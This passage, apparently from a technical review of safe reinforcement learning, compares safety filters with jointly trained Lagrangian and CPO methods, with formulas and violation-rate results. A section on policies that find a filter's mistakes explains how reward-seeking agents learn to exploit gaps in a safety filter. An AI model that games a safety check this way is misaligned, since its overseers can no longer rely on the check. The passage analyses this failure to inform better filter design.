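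Engineers therefore have to retest the filter with each new proposer. They also have to retest if they replace the filter, because a policy trained with one filter adapts to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the task policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

### Policies that find the filter's mistakes

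A policy can find a filter's mistakes just by searching for reward. Suppose a filter wrongly approves 1 per cent of the unsafe short cuts past a crater. A rover that tries one at random has a 1 per cent chance of approval. If the short cuts save time and the policy can propose 300 of them, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the filter approves, assuming the errors are independent. Reinforcement learning then favours that short cut for as long as it increases reward.

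Training the task policy on reward alone can make this worse. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the task policy's objective has no safety term. If the filter misses a violation that doesn't reduce the reward, training does not discourage the policy from repeating it. Designers can end the episode at every violation, as in the cart-pole experiments, so that the agent loses future rewards, but the policy can learn from this only after a failure.

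A filter can also exploit errors when it searches for safe actions. In the block-pulling test of UNISafe, the imitation policy failed in 44 per cent of runs with no filter, 51 per cent with an ordinary filter and 15 per cent with a filter that treated disagreement between its networks as danger. These results show how much damage overconfidence can do, but not how much worse the damage becomes when a task policy learns from reward to get past the filter.

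*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar remedy while the agent is still learning. Its filter has to keep the agent away from both failures and areas where the model of the dynamics is very uncertain. As the agent collects data, the model improves and the filter lets the agent go further. On a goal-reaching cart-pole and a simulated walking robot, the method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established safe learning methods. A reduction of that size would turn 1,000 failures into about 10, which is still too many for a team with one robot.

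### Harmful goals and goals out of reach

An executor checks whether the agent can travel safely by the executor's measure of safety, not whether the goal is worth reaching or whether reaching it would harm someone. ReGuard's shopping test measured only the cart total, so a $40 order for something dangerous would pass under its $50 limit. Even a perfect filter would allow the order, because by definition it never changes an action that its safety function counts as safe. Preventing such harm requires either a separate check of the proposer's goals or a safety function that includes the harm.

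A cautious executor may keep the agent from ever reaching its goal. The strict open-ground version of Safe Stochastic Explorer left 23 per cent of its runs unfinished, and UNISafe left 28 per cent unfinished with the imitation policy. Whether this is acceptable depends on the task, since a rover can wait for instructions but a drone with a nearly empty battery can't.

As and colleagues object that filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". A filter that only accepts or replaces actions does not seek new information about safety. If a rover's policy never proposes going near the edge of the certified ground, the rover may never take the reading that would certify a route to the goal. GoOSE's executor does more than filter, because it chooses measurements that could certify the proposed state. It can still fail to reach that state if no safe measurement provides enough evidence.

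Sometimes no safe action exists, for example after a hard push. An ordinary filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposal, and here that search has no answer. Zhang and colleagues train their filter to minimise a sum instead. When every action is unsafe, the sum is

$$\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \lambda H(a),$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $H(a)$ is the predicted worst harm after action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. Let $a^*$ be the least harmful action and $D$ the greatest distance between any two actions. The action $\hat a$ that minimises the sum can't score worse than $a^*$, so

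$$H(\hat a) - H(a^*) \le \frac{\lVert a^* - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2}{\lambda} \le \frac{D^2}{\lambda}.$$

If actions range from −1 to 1, $D$ is 2, and with $\lambda$ at 1,000 the extra predicted harm is at most 0.004. This limit assumes the filter finds the exact minimum, but the actual filter is a neural network that only approximates it. The limit also applies only to predicted harm, so it offers no protection if the prediction is wrong.

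### Training for reward and safety together

The main alternative is to train a single policy for both reward and safety. *Lagrangian methods* look for the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ is the expected cost, $d$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the price of exceeding it. The software raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below, but never below zero. With a budget of 25, a cost of 45 and a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains the difficulty of choosing the first value. If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent may violate the constraint while learning, and if it is too large, the agent may learn too slowly.

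*Constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, restricts each update of the policy instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of the update:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta \le \eta.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the policy's parameters, and $g$ and $b$ estimate how reward and cost respond to it. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, using the matrix $H$ to measure how much the policy's behaviour changes. If the current cost is 20 and the budget is 25, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 5. The real cost can rise by more, because the prediction assumes that cost changes linearly with the parameters. A simpler method, which *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) includes in its benchmark, maximises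 reward while the policy is within budget and reduces cost when it is not.

Joint training has advantages. A policy that has learned about the crater can turn early, while a filter that makes the smallest correction at each step may leave the rover creeping along the rim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest immediate correction may not give the most reward in the long run. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated overrides made the system oscillate. A jointly trained policy has no filter, and it doesn't need a seed set or a safe fallback before training starts.

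Supporters of filters reply that designers can train the task policy with the filter in place, so that it learns the long-term effects of each override. Oh and colleagues prove that the best attainable reward with a perfect filter equals the best reward a safe policy can earn without one. The filter does not change safe actions, so every safe policy earns the same reward with or without it, and any other policy, once filtered, behaves like some safe policy. The proof does not show that learning is equally fast, and the result no longer holds if the filter is too cautious. For example, if the best safe route crosses one patch that the filter wrongly forbids, the agent will never learn that route.

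Zhang and colleagues also argue that joint training causes its own interference. When a safer action earns less reward, the safety part of the objective pushes the policy towards it and the reward part pushes the policy away. A fixed penalty can permit violations if it is low or make the policy too cautious if it is high, while adjusting the penalty automatically can make training unstable.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures how often joint methods break their limits during training under three ways of adjusting $\lambda$. The classical method adds a fraction of each round's excess cost to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ reflects the accumulated excess. PID control, a standard engineering method, also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. ADRC estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The table shows the violation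 rates during training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Simulated task | Classical | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

The new method did best on all four tasks but still broke the constraint in 21 to 50 per cent of cases. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO earned relatively high rewards on four simulated tasks, which supports joint training as far as performance is concerned. But its cost during training stayed close to or above the limit.

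Oh and colleagues tested filtered agents on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The agents had no violations during training and afterwards performed as well as unfiltered baselines or better. This is good evidence that a filter need not reduce performance, but weaker evidence that agents can explore an unknown environment safely, because the theory assumes that a perfect filter exists before training begins. A fair comparison would also count any failures that occurred while building the filter.

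Zhang and colleagues compared controllers after training, including two that treat safety as a constraint during joint training and one that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. On a simple task in which a point accelerates along a line, their method had no violations from starting states where safety was possible, and it earned more reward than any other method that stayed safe. When their humanoid had to walk while avoiding the protected region, it had a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. But their filter learned partly from unsafe experience, so these results don't show that the robot could have learned safely in the real world.

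The violation rates of Lagrangian methods and filters also measure different things. A Lagrangian method can break its budget because its average cost is slightly too high, while a single collision is a violation for a filter meant to prevent all collisions. Joint training is therefore a reasonable choice when the constraint is a budget, such as energy use, or when the agent trains in a simulator where violations do no damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating a Lagrangian method as a hard safety filter for physical machines, and advises that these machines often still need safeguards during training and deployment.
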